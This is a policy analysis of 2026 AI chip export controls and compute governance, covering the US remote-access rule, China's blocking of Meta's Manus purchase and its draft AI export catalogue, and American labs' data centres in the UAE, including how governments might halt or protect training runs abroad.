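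A court may never decide the matter. Congress exempted BIS's export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge an agency's rules. A chip supplier that needs hundreds of BIS licences also has good reason not to sue the agency.

Past deployments could cause more litigation, because companies might face penalties for them. Morrison Foerster objects that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data centres that Chinese firms used remotely. Operators have a good defence, because they relied on opinions BIS gave in 2009 and 2014, and in May 2026 BIS told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using their chips. The 90-day period also helps them, since a government that thought their services plainly illegal would have had little reason to let them continue until February.

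That defence is less useful to a company that bought particular machines on a Chinese customer's instructions, as Megaspeed's records suggest it did for Alibaba. The old opinions protected companies that sold computing power as a service, but probably not purchasing agents.

### Enforcement and cost

BIS took two years to investigate and blacklist Megaspeed. Under the new rule, it must process licences for every advanced chip that goes to five countries, except chips for American companies, and read monthly reports on those exempt chips. It must also judge large data centres with Chinese tenants case by case. Much of this work will arrive at the same time, before the February deadline.

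The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Stan quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think-tank, who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The officials who must now decide what "linked" and "significant" mean in each case may have had little part in choosing those words.

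The rule's defenders can answer that it doesn't depend on BIS finding every breach. Suppliers, banks and landlords already check their customers because they fear losing access to chips, and a few well-known companies account for much of the demand. ByteDance would find it much harder to hide 36,000 B200s than a Malaysian company with local directors would to hide 800 H100s on another firm's behalf, so the rule will probably work well against the largest clusters and badly near its threshold. That may be enough to keep Chinese labs from training the most advanced models.

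American suppliers also stand to lose sales. The chips for ByteDance's Malaysian cluster alone were worth $2.5 billion. Nvidia loses little while buyers are queuing for its newest chips, because a server that doesn't go to Johor can go to Texas. Its losses will grow if supply catches up with demand. The companies that built data centres in Johor for Chinese tenants are in a worse position because they can't move the buildings.

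Nvidia has long argued that export controls create customers for Huawei. If the Institute for Progress is right that remote access will make up over a fifth of Chinese developers' computing power, they would have a lot to replace without it. But Huawei already has more potential customers in China than chips to sell them, and more orders would not raise its output this year because manufacturing is the limit. Nvidia's argument is stronger over a longer period, because guaranteed demand helps to pay for new factories and developers who can't rent Nvidia chips will write more of their software for Huawei's.

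The November rule is also meant to slow that process. Factories that make advanced chips must presume that a chip is a restricted AI processor unless its designer meets certain conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security has now given designers in countries that face a licence requirement fewer ways to overcome this presumption. A Chinese company that designs its own chips to replace the ones it can no longer rent will find it harder to have them made abroad, though the rule doesn't stop it from using a Chinese factory.

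### Beijing's response

China's government objected the day after Washington released the rule. A commerce ministry spokesperson accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry called the restrictions economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", China's usual term for American laws that apply abroad.

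Both ministries also complained that the rule went against what the two countries had agreed, and the commerce ministry cited a consensus between their leaders. The warning came days before a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). The commerce ministry made its threat conditional and asked for talks in the same statement, so the threat looks more like an opening position for that meeting than a decision to retaliate. Washington has already suspended an export rule on affiliates as part of a trade deal with China, so Beijing has reason to think it can bargain over this one.

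The commerce ministry's complaint about trade with other countries closely matches the grounds for using its 2021 blocking rules, but ordering Chinese companies not to comply would achieve little here, because the licence requirement falls on the companies that supply and operate the chips. Most of those are American, Taiwanese or South-east Asian. China's controls on rare earths, which it tightened in 2025 during an earlier dispute, would hurt American industry far more.

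In their statements, the ministries defended Chinese firms' right to rent chips but did not offer to supervise how the firms use them. They did not mention what the firms were training in Johor or whether Beijing had any say in it.

### What the rule leaves unregulated

Apart from the exemption for recommender systems, the main conditions in the November rule concern who the customer is, where the chips are and how many the customer uses. A Chinese lab can use 800 H100s in Johor only if the operator has a licence, even if the lab tests its models carefully. An American lab could use 100,000 there with only a monthly report, and the rule does not require it to test anything.

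BIS decides licence applications case by case, so it could go further and approve a large Chinese lease on condition that the tenant submits its model to outside testing. The tenant would then have a safety duty that neighbouring American tenants did not. BIS has announced no such condition, and testing would not achieve the rule's stated purpose, which is to keep computing power from firms that might help China's army and intelligence services.

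If BIS refuses the licence, the Chinese lab can move its training to Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, where it will run more slowly and under whatever rules Beijing chooses to enforce.

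## China's hold on its AI firms abroad

The Chinese government has less control over a company that has moved its head office to Singapore than over one in Hangzhou. In 2026 it decided that Meta should not own Manus, a start-up that had made that move.

### The sale of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, software that plans and carries out tasks with many steps, such as researching a market and writing a report on it. Its engineers developed the agent in China, and it attracted a lot of attention in the spring of 2025. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*, recounts that the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December Meta, the American owner of Facebook, announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion and build the agent into products such as its Meta AI assistant. *China's new investment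 rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) describes moving to Singapore and then selling to a Silicon Valley giant as a playbook for Chinese start-ups.

Beijing treated the American company's purchase of Manus as a foreign acquisition of a Chinese asset, although Manus was Singaporean by the headquarters test. Within two weeks of the news, several ministries had opened an investigation. In March 2026 the authorities barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China, according to press reports cited by CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre that studies export controls, in *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定*. The *Straits Times*, relaying the *Financial Times*, reported that the restriction applied to the company's founders.

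In April China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), prohibited the purchase through its office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, and told the parties to cancel it. Manus considered raising about $1 billion to unwind the takeover. In August the company announced that it had ended the arrangement with Meta and was independent again.

### What worked on a company that had left

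The founders seem to have been Beijing's best source of leverage. An exit ban can hold only people who are in China, so it would not have worked if the founders had stayed in Singapore. According to the reports, officials barred them from leaving a month before formally prohibiting the deal.

The technology's Chinese origin gave Beijing a claim regardless of where the head office was. In Rong's summary, Manus developed its technology in China, set up a shell company in Singapore and sold both to an American giant. Fudan University's development institute called this going abroad by taking a bath, because the company washed off its nationality. The claim was probably weaker in law than it sounds. The prohibition came from the office that reviews foreign investment, and six months later Beijing was still only proposing to add advanced AI agents to its list of controlled technologies.

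There is little evidence that pressure on ordinary staff mattered. The core staff had already moved, and only the founders were reported to be under travel restrictions. Employees who hold Chinese passports and want to go home have some reason to stay on good terms with Beijing, but outsiders could not easily tell whether this affected what they did.

Meta may also have given way because of its Chinese customers, and a buyer without any might have fought harder. Meta reported about $18 billion of revenue from customers in China in 2024, roughly a ninth of its total, mostly from Chinese companies that advertise to people elsewhere.

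The Manus case is good evidence that Beijing can stop the sale of a company that has left China, but much weaker evidence that it can stop such a company from training models. A sale is public and needs the founders' cooperation, while a company can begin a training run without telling anyone. Manus had also built its agent largely on models that other companies had trained, so investigators had no large training run to consider.

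### The outbound investment regulation

Premier Li Qiang signed a regulation on outbound investment on 5 May 2026, soon after the Manus prohibition, and it took effect on 1 July. It has 34 articles, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026). Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) describes it as the first regulation that the State Council, China's cabinet, has dedicated to outbound investment. Until then, separate agencies had mostly issued their own rules. Officials from the justice ministry, the NDRC and the commerce ministry told reporters that the regulation's main aims were to protect Chinese investors abroad and to safeguard the country's sovereignty, security and development interests.

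Chinese companies still file or seek approval for foreign investments much as before. The larger change is that the national security review becomes a separate procedure (CMS, *China issues new regulation governing outbound investment activities*, 2026). The NDRC and the commerce ministry will lead the reviews (Haynes Boone, *China’s First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation*, 2026).

The regulation applies to companies, other organisations and individuals resident in China, according to *《国务院关于对外投资的规定》新规速递* by 解, 黄 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. It covers anyone who contributes assets or provides loans or guarantees to gain ownership, control or management of a foreign company or asset, even indirectly. A founder who sets up a Singapore company with personal savings is therefore an outbound investor.

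The law firm Morrison Foerster identifies two provisions that would have mattered for Manus. Restrictions on technology exports now explicitly apply when a company sends technical staff abroad or trains people across the border, as well as when it sells a patent. Chinese regulators may also review deals and reorganisations wholly outside China that could affect national security, wherever the companies are incorporated. The firm expects start-ups to find it much harder to shed their Chinese nationality through offshore companies.

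A Chinese developer that buys or founds a data-centre company in Malaysia is clearly making an investment of this kind, while one that rents chips there is probably just buying a service. The leases that pass through Megaspeed are harder to classify. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary agreed to pay more than $2 billion in deposits and held a pledge over equipment in Malaysia, which looks much like financing in return for rights over an asset. If the NDRC took that view, it could review the largest leases without a new law, though it has given no sign of wanting to.

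### Exit bans

Soon after the Manus founders' case, the State Council created a clearer power to stop people from leaving China, which suggests the case may have exposed a legal weakness. The State Council announced its regulation on exit and entry on 31 July, and the regulation took effect on 15 September. Article 4 lets the authorities stop Chinese citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on export control or on technology imports and exports in a way that could endanger industrial or technological security. CISTEC connects this article with the Manus ban and regards it as an explicit legal basis for such measures.

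According to *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit* (Mok, 2026), the regulation also lets officials bar a Chinese citizen from leaving China if that person did something illegal in another country that harmed China's security or interests. The bar lasts six months to three years from the day the person returns. The relevant State Council department makes the decision, or the government of the person's home province does once a Chinese embassy or consulate has verified the facts.

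These powers are narrower than some headlines suggest. *841 号令深度解读* (宋 and 管, 2026) points out that they do not require every engineer to ask permission before travelling abroad. They also do not affect someone who never returns to China. A founder with elderly parents in Wuhan will take a possible three-year ban seriously, but one whose whole family has settled in Singapore may hold meetings there instead. Giving up Chinese citizenship does not fully protect a founder, because an older law lets the authorities stop foreigners suspected in a criminal case from leaving.

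China's power over conduct abroad could help enforce a promise about AI training, because it applies to individuals and does not require Malaysia's cooperation. But the conduct has to be illegal, so an engineer who helped train an untested model in Johor would be at risk only if a Chinese rule required the test or if the work involved an unlicensed export of technology.

### The draft technology catalogue

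China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The July 2025 version mainly added methods for making lithium-ion batteries, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The public could comment until 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

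A large model would need an export licence if it met any one of three criteria, according to Rong:

- its developer trained it with at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Under the draft, the origin of a model's training data can matter more than the model's size. The draft would require a licence for any model trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" and then offered as a service, and would ban the export of any model trained on "core data", a more sensitive category. It would also ban the export of powerful agents made mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

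The thresholds would affect only a few companies. Rong lists Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as having more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. DeepSeek has already published the model's weights, though, and the draft exempts technology made public through open-source release or academic papers. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu could not rely on that exemption.

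The treatment of a model that meets the criteria depends on what the company does with it. The table is based on the answers the commerce ministry's spokesperson gave reporters on 16 October. An API lets other companies' software send requests to the model.

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, an app or a website | Not a technology export |
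| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not a technology export |
| Installs the model in its own cloud abroad | Export, with a near-automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Export, with an ordinary licence |
| Releases the model as open source | Export, with a near-automatic licence |

The difference between access and installation matters for data centres abroad. Under the draft, a company that answers Indonesian customers from servers in Guizhou exports nothing. If it copies the model to Johor to answer them faster, it has probably exported the model, even though the customers still only use an API.

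Part of this system is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before they sell a listed technology to a foreign party, license it for use abroad or let a foreign party take control of its owner. They must name the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected price. According to a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, DeepSeek and MiniMax have both registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and foreign licensing (玉渊谭天, 2026, *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*). Registration is not approval, but it would have warned Beijing about Manus earlier if the company's agent had met the draft's criteria, which include the ability to split a job into at least 20 steps with a set level of accuracy.

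### A training run in Johor

Suppose a Chinese lab's Malaysian subsidiary trains a model with 10^27 FLOP, ten times the figure in the draft catalogue. That figure does not limit the training run. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the basic test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to another country, and a model trained from scratch in Johor has never been in China. If staff in Malaysia also wrote the code, the ministry has no export to license.

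Few labs divide their work so neatly. Engineers in Hangzhou would probably send training code to Johor and use methods the lab developed on earlier models. They might also send an earlier model's weights as a starting point. The code, methods and weights could each count as an export if the technology met the draft's criteria. Sending engineers to Malaysia could also count, because the outbound regulation now treats staff travel as a possible transfer of technology.

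Beijing does not seem eager to stop such exports. The draft promises near-automatic licences for computing centres that Chinese companies build and operate themselves abroad, which are the sites that have needed an American licence for advanced chips since 2023. Chinese labs have done much of their foreign training on rented clusters, and the easy licences do not obviously cover a cluster rented from a company like Speedmatrix, but a lab could try to argue that the risks there were similarly easy to control.

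The draft would make it harder for a lab to hide a run of 10^27 FLOP by splitting it between two countries. If the lab stopped at 9 × 10^26 FLOP in China and copied the weights to Malaysia, the model would already exceed the draft's computing threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the lab would need an export licence and the ministry would know that the weights had left. To stay below that threshold, the lab would have to copy the weights before completing a tenth of the training. A model with 2 trillion parameters would need a licence even then, because its size is fixed before training begins.

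Beijing could also reach training abroad by restricting data exports. In July 2026 regulators discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to limit transfers of key data for training models overseas, according to two people cited in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. A strict limit could stop a training run in Johor before it started, because the developer could not legally send the data there. The published draft went less far, at least in its treatment of models, whose export it controls according to the data used to train them.

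### Safety and loss of technology

The commerce ministry gives safety as a reason for the catalogue. Its spokesperson spoke of keeping AI under human control and of the harm that could result if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained dangerous technology. The proposed list of banned exports includes AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself. A government worried only about commercial secrets would have less reason to include it.

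But an export rule protects against a dangerous model only by keeping it in the country. As officials and lawyers describe them, none of the three sets of rules requires a company to test a model before training, report the size of a foreign run or stop if the model behaves badly. A lab could get its licence, send the code to Johor and train a model that nobody had examined. The ministry could also decide that a model was too valuable to export and refuse it a licence even if it had passed every safety test.

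Article 5 of the outbound regulation, a general provision, comes closest to covering unsafe training abroad. According to CISTEC's outline of the regulation, it forbids investors to endanger national security or harm the public interest through their investments and related activities, which could plausibly include training a model at a foreign subsidiary. Officials might use the article to punish a company after an accident, but it does not specify what tests or limits Beijing requires beforehand, and another government could hardly treat it as a promise.

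The 玉渊谭天 commentary argues that testing a large model takes far less computing power than training one, so research institutes and government departments can do it too. It uses this to defend China's choice of objective criteria for exports. The same point would support a safety rule requiring Chinese labs to submit their models for testing wherever they train them, and the tests could take place in China. The commentary does not draw that conclusion, and closes with an argument about stopping companies from leaking core technology under cover of business deals.

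China's rules on public AI services address safety, but they would not cover a model that a subsidiary trains in Johor and sells only outside China.

### Tight control or tolerance

Some observers see the 2026 rules as one campaign to keep people, money and technology in China. IANS's *China’s new ‘digital iron curtain’* (2026), which relays a Nepalese news report, groups the exit bans with limits on capital and the Manus case. Lim and Loo cite a Bloomberg report that Chinese officials told promising AI firms in April to refuse American money unless they had government approval. Asia Times (2026) interprets the exit regulation as an attempt to stop experienced engineers from taking know-how abroad.

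People who help Chinese companies expand are calmer. An entrepreneur in Singapore told Lim and Loo that the founders she works with were largely unfazed, because they already knew Chinese law on talent and data would follow them. An adviser at a Singapore firm thought Beijing still wanted companies to go abroad, but under certain conditions. Both have an interest in saying so, since their work depends on Chinese companies coming to Singapore. A lawyer who advises such companies expected AI firms to ask for more approvals when in doubt, which would slow their deals.

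The draft catalogue supports the view that Beijing tolerates its firms computing abroad. It offers near-automatic licences for overseas computing centres, which officials would not do if they wanted to bring training home. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that the authorities had discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, but the October draft does not restrict access through APIs or apps. Lawyers who took part in the consultations told 玉渊谭天 that the ministries had adopted many of the companies' suggestions.

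Beijing has an obvious reason to tolerate Chinese labs training models abroad. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party attributes China's dependence on foreign cloud computing to its weakness in chipmaking equipment. A Chinese lab that trains a model in Johor uses better chips than it could buy at home, and its owners in Hangzhou keep the model. Selling Manus to Meta would instead have transferred technology from China to an American company. It makes sense for Beijing to block the sale and tolerate the training.

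Much of this is inferred from a draft that the ministries could still change. How they treat the first large rented cluster would be better evidence. If the commerce ministry readily licenses a lab to copy a top-ten model to a Malaysian company's chips, it is willing to let valuable weights sit on machines that Chinese officials cannot inspect. A refusal would bring some training back to China, even if the ministry were concerned only about theft.

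## American labs in the Gulf

The American government has leverage over an American lab in Abu Dhabi that the Chinese government lacks over a Chinese lab in Johor, because the United States also controls the supply of chips. From 2024 American officials used this control to obtain promises about security. In July 2026 they stopped requiring chip licences for most of the companies involved, which removed their easiest way to impose further conditions.

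### Stargate UAE and its Saudi counterparts

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Stargate UAE, the first phase, accounts for 1 gigawatt. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* names the company's partners as Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and G42, the Emirati AI company that leads the project and is OpenAI's landlord there. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

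Under the partners' 2025 plan, G42 builds the site, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. G42 probably also owns the chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. If so, OpenAI would be a tenant, much as Alibaba was in Johor, but would also help run the cluster it rents.

It is unclear whether any of Stargate UAE was running in early December 2026. The partners had promised the first 200 megawatts during 2026, and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still gave that schedule in late October. On 23 November Epoch AI listed the site as under construction, with no capacity in use, and projected that the 200 megawatts would be ready on 1 December. But its newest satellite image was a year old, and it had based the projection partly on a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman, which was itself more than a year late.

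Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts will hold 253,000 H100-equivalents and cost $7.6 billion. It expects the full gigawatt, with about 2 million H100-equivalents, in January 2028. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, the first stage could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about two months, and the full cluster could finish one in a week.

Humain, which is backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, is the kingdom's counterpart to G42. Elon Musk's xAI said in November 2025 that it would use a 500-megawatt data centre that Humain planned to build, and Amazon agreed to install and manage up to 150,000 AI chips for Humain in Riyadh. Al-Eqtisadiah, a Saudi newspaper, reported in September 2026 that Humain planned more than 6 gigawatts in all and hoped to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. Much less has arrived than was planned. Humain had advertised 600,000 Nvidia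 chips over three years, and *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis on the American national security law site Just Security, reports that it received at least some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in December 2025.

### Training or inference

No American lab is known to have trained a frontier model in the Gulf. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was using its Nvidia chips in the UAE to give customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, which is inference rather than training.

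OpenAI's public case for Stargate UAE also fits inference better than training. OpenAI says that up to half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the site, which is an advantage only for inference. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has described the cluster as big enough to connect every Emirati government agency and company to the most advanced models. Local demand is growing too. In November 2026, ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, signed a multi-year deal to use OpenAI's Frontier agents through G42 (Stanciuc, 2026, *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*). The deal doesn't establish where the agents will run, since ADNOC could use them from servers in Texas.

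None of this commits OpenAI to using the site for inference rather than training. The first stage is large enough for a frontier training run, and the American rules for the UAE do not distinguish between the two uses. Inference also poses its own risk to the home government, because a lab that runs its best model in Abu Dhabi must keep a copy of the weights there.

### From assurances to a ceiling

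The American government set its first conditions through a private company, Microsoft. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments in an agreement that Microsoft described as binding. American officials worried mainly about G42's links with China, and G42 reportedly agreed to remove equipment made by Huawei. Nobody has published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell what would count as a breach or who would decide.

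The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited how much computing American firms could do abroad. It divided the world into three tiers (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). Close allies could buy chips freely, China and other embargoed countries could not buy them, and more than 120 countries in the middle tier, including the UAE, faced caps. American cloud companies with the widest privileges would have had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. They could have put no more than a quarter of it outside the United States and its close allies, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

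Stargate UAE would have been hard to fit under that last limit of 7%. OpenAI's whole capacity is about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and 7% of that is 119,000, less than half of what Epoch AI expects in the first 200 megawatts. To put 2 million in Abu Dhabi, a company would have needed about 29 million worldwide. The rule counted a cloud company's chips, not its tenant's, so the actual calculation would have used Oracle's total, and any chips that G42 owned would have come under separate caps. Still, a gigawatt in one middle-tier country was the kind of project the rule was meant to prevent.

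The rule's export control on closed model weights would also have covered some weights produced abroad with American technology, so US export law could have applied to a model trained from scratch in Abu Dhabi. China's draft technology catalogue has no equivalent because it covers only technology that leaves China.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave two reasons for the rule: America should not "offshore this critical technology", and the world's AI should run "on American rails". A large American data centre in Abu Dhabi spreads American AI but also moves it offshore. The Biden administration tried to balance the two aims with percentage limits, and the Trump administration chose to spread American AI.

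The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. Companies would have had to start complying with most of the rule two days later. The department argued that it would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with other countries, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the rule in November 2026. A replacement ceiling seems unlikely under this administration, because the official in charge of export controls told Congress in July 2026 that it no longer planned to replace the rule.

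### The chip deal and the licences

Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi began two days after the Commerce Department's announcement. Middle East AI News reported in *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* that the agreement that followed allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In return, the Emiratis agreed to invest in data centres in the United States and, Reuters reported, to cut their AI ties with China.

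The chips still needed licences, which came slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of 35,000 Blackwell chips to G42 and Humain. Accounts of the decision leave it unclear whether this was the total or the number for each company. Just Security describes the chips as enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country, which suggests that each company was allowed 35,000. Epoch AI's figures also support this reading. If the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE's capacity are used for GB300 chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s, they will power roughly 100,000 chips. At that rate, 35,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts, while 17,500 would need only 35.

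Even the larger number would fill only about a third of Stargate UAE's first stage. The first batch of chips reached the UAE in May 2026, according to the Emirati ambassador in Washington, but nobody has said how many it contained.

The licences gave American officials bargaining power while they lasted. The Commerce Department reportedly approved the exports only after pressing the UAE to honour its investment pledges, and it attached what it called "rigorous security and reporting requirements". But officials used the delay partly to get money for American projects, and there is no sign that they asked for safety tests or advance notice of large training runs.

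### The July 2026 easing

BIS changed the arrangement on 10 July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the official text of the rule, moves the UAE into the same export category as many American allies. It keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempts three groups of recipients:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces;
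- G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42;
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries, namely Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Anthropic is not on the list, so it would have to apply for approval before bringing chips into the country on the same terms. It could presumably still rent from Amazon or Google.

G42 and Core42 lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" by then or BIS extends it. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't define this phrase. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. That would make it American by share ownership, but Sheikh Tahnoun could keep control through voting rights, and the engineers and data centres would stay in Abu Dhabi. The headquarters test would depend on whether G42 moved its senior managers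 to the United States.

Lawyers and critics disagree about how much control Washington gave up. Just Security argues that G42 can now buy millions of chips without the earlier security conditions, and that limits on remote Chinese users ended with the licences that contained them. Morgan Lewis stresses that every end user of a licence-free shipment must be on the approved list and that the ordinary controls on dangerous uses still apply.

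The November 2026 rule on remote access settles part of this disagreement. The July text did not exempt approved companies from end-use controls, and the new restriction on data centres with large Chinese tenants is one of those controls. A supplier that knew G42 would rent 10,000 H100s to Alibaba would therefore need a licence to ship them. Just Security's objection is weaker now than it was in July, though G42 could still take on a Chinese tenant below the threshold.

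The November rule changed much less for American tenants. It requires monthly reports on chips for American companies only in the five countries with the stricter licence requirement, which do not include the UAE. The reporting duty would therefore cover OpenAI's chips in Johor but not those in Abu Dhabi.

The table sets out what outsiders can know about the terms in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Main terms for the Emirati side | What is public |
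|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's investment in G42, April 2024 | Security assurances; reported removal of Huawei equipment | That an agreement exists, but not its text |
| US–UAE chip deal, May 2025 | Fewer AI ties with China; investment in American data centres | The general aims; the chip numbers come from press reports |
| Licence for G42, November 2025 | Security and reporting requirements | The number of chips, but not the detailed requirements |
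| Easing for the UAE, July 2026 | G42 must become American or reapply by April 2027 | The full text, without a definition of "U.S. companies" |

### If Washington ordered a halt

If OpenAI were training a model in Abu Dhabi and the US government wanted to stop the run, the president might have to rely on emergency economic powers, because Congress has not passed a law specifically allowing officials to halt training runs. A court could review the use of those powers. If OpenAI accepted the order, its engineers could probably stop the run from San Francisco within minutes.

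The chips and the half-trained model would stay where they were. Developers save copies of a model during training so that they can resume after a fault, and whoever held the latest copy, the code and the passwords could continue the training. OpenAI could make this much harder by encrypting the copies and keeping the keys in the United States. Washington would be sensible to require that before a run begins, because afterwards it would depend on G42's cooperation.

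G42 would have strong reasons to cooperate. If Epoch AI's projections are right, about seven-eighths of the computing power for the full gigawatt will still be undelivered when the first stage opens. BIS could withdraw G42's approval or put it on the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed. This threat will weaken with every shipment. By 2028 G42 might have all 2 million H100-equivalents, and Washington could then threaten to withhold only spare parts, software support and the next generation of chips. If the American government expects to need conditions in 2028, it should ask for them before most of the chips arrive.

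The UAE could enforce a halt more easily than Washington could, because it can cut the campus's electricity. It could also do so for its own purposes. According to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), the campus at full capacity could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. Emirati officials will therefore have to decide how to ration electricity between the campus and everyone else in a hot summer.

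Halting inference would be more contentious than halting training. If Washington stopped a training run, people in Abu Dhabi would lose some rent. If it ordered OpenAI to withdraw a dangerous model already in use, the withdrawal might disrupt the state oil company and government offices. The Emirati authorities could then order G42 to keep the service running, much as France requisitioned Dresser France. A lab that wanted to obey its home government would need a way to disable the model remotely before anyone locked its staff out.

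Washington might also hesitate to give the order. The Federal Register text values Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) says Gulf funds are reportedly discussing whether to join an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Just Security notes that, before the November 2025 licences, the UAE's national security adviser had paid half a billion dollars for a share of a cryptocurrency business that the Trump family had started with the family of the president's Middle East envoy. The timing doesn't prove that the purchase affected the licences, but an official deciding whether to confront G42 would know that its owner had business with the president's family.

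### Seizure and attack

The UAE looks unlikely to seize the site in the near future. It would gain many chips and perhaps some model weights, but it would lose its supplier and damage its relations with the United States, whose troops help defend it. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American forces. It is easier to imagine a quieter dispute in which an Emirati court or ministry orders the operator to hand over data or refuses to let American inspectors in.

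The war with Iran began in February 2026, and in March Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region had still not fully recovered by September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again.

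A strike on a training cluster need not destroy the model. If the lab sends a saved copy to the United States every few hours, it can resume training there with little lost work, provided it has enough spare chips. Without such copies, it could lose months of work. Losing the chips would be expensive. Epoch AI expects the first stage alone to cost $7.6 billion, and G42 would bear most of the loss if it owns the chips.

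The Emiratis are revising their plans for the campus in response. Reuters' sources expect the first phase to go ahead with extra protection and the rest to be spread across a network of data centres around the country instead of a single 10-square-mile site. Officials are considering missile and drone interceptors, underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

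Putting data centres inside mountains would make them safer but harder to monitor, because satellite images would be of little use for estimating their capacity. If China and the United States ever agreed to limit AI training, China would have good reason to worry about American chips in Emirati tunnels, even if the Emiratis had put them there only to protect them from Iran.

### Whether to build there

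The main American argument for building in the Gulf is that the region will buy AI from someone. If American companies supply the chips, cloud and models, the UAE has less reason to turn to China, and Washington keeps some influence there. G42's reported removal of Huawei equipment is the best evidence for this argument, because G42 had earlier links to China and changed its suppliers to get American technology.

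The threat that the UAE would otherwise turn to Huawei is less convincing, at least for now. Huawei cannot meet demand even in China, so the UAE could not have filled a gigawatt campus with Huawei chips this year. Washington could have asked for more without much risk of losing the deal, though its position will weaken if Chinese production grows. The Gulf states are also keeping other options open. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, recently put more money into a data centre near Paris for the French developer Mistral.

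Speed was the main commercial attraction. Just Security puts the average time to connect a 100-megawatt data centre before the war at about 22 months in the UAE, compared with two years in the United States. It calculates that a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year would together push returns in the UAE below those in the United States.

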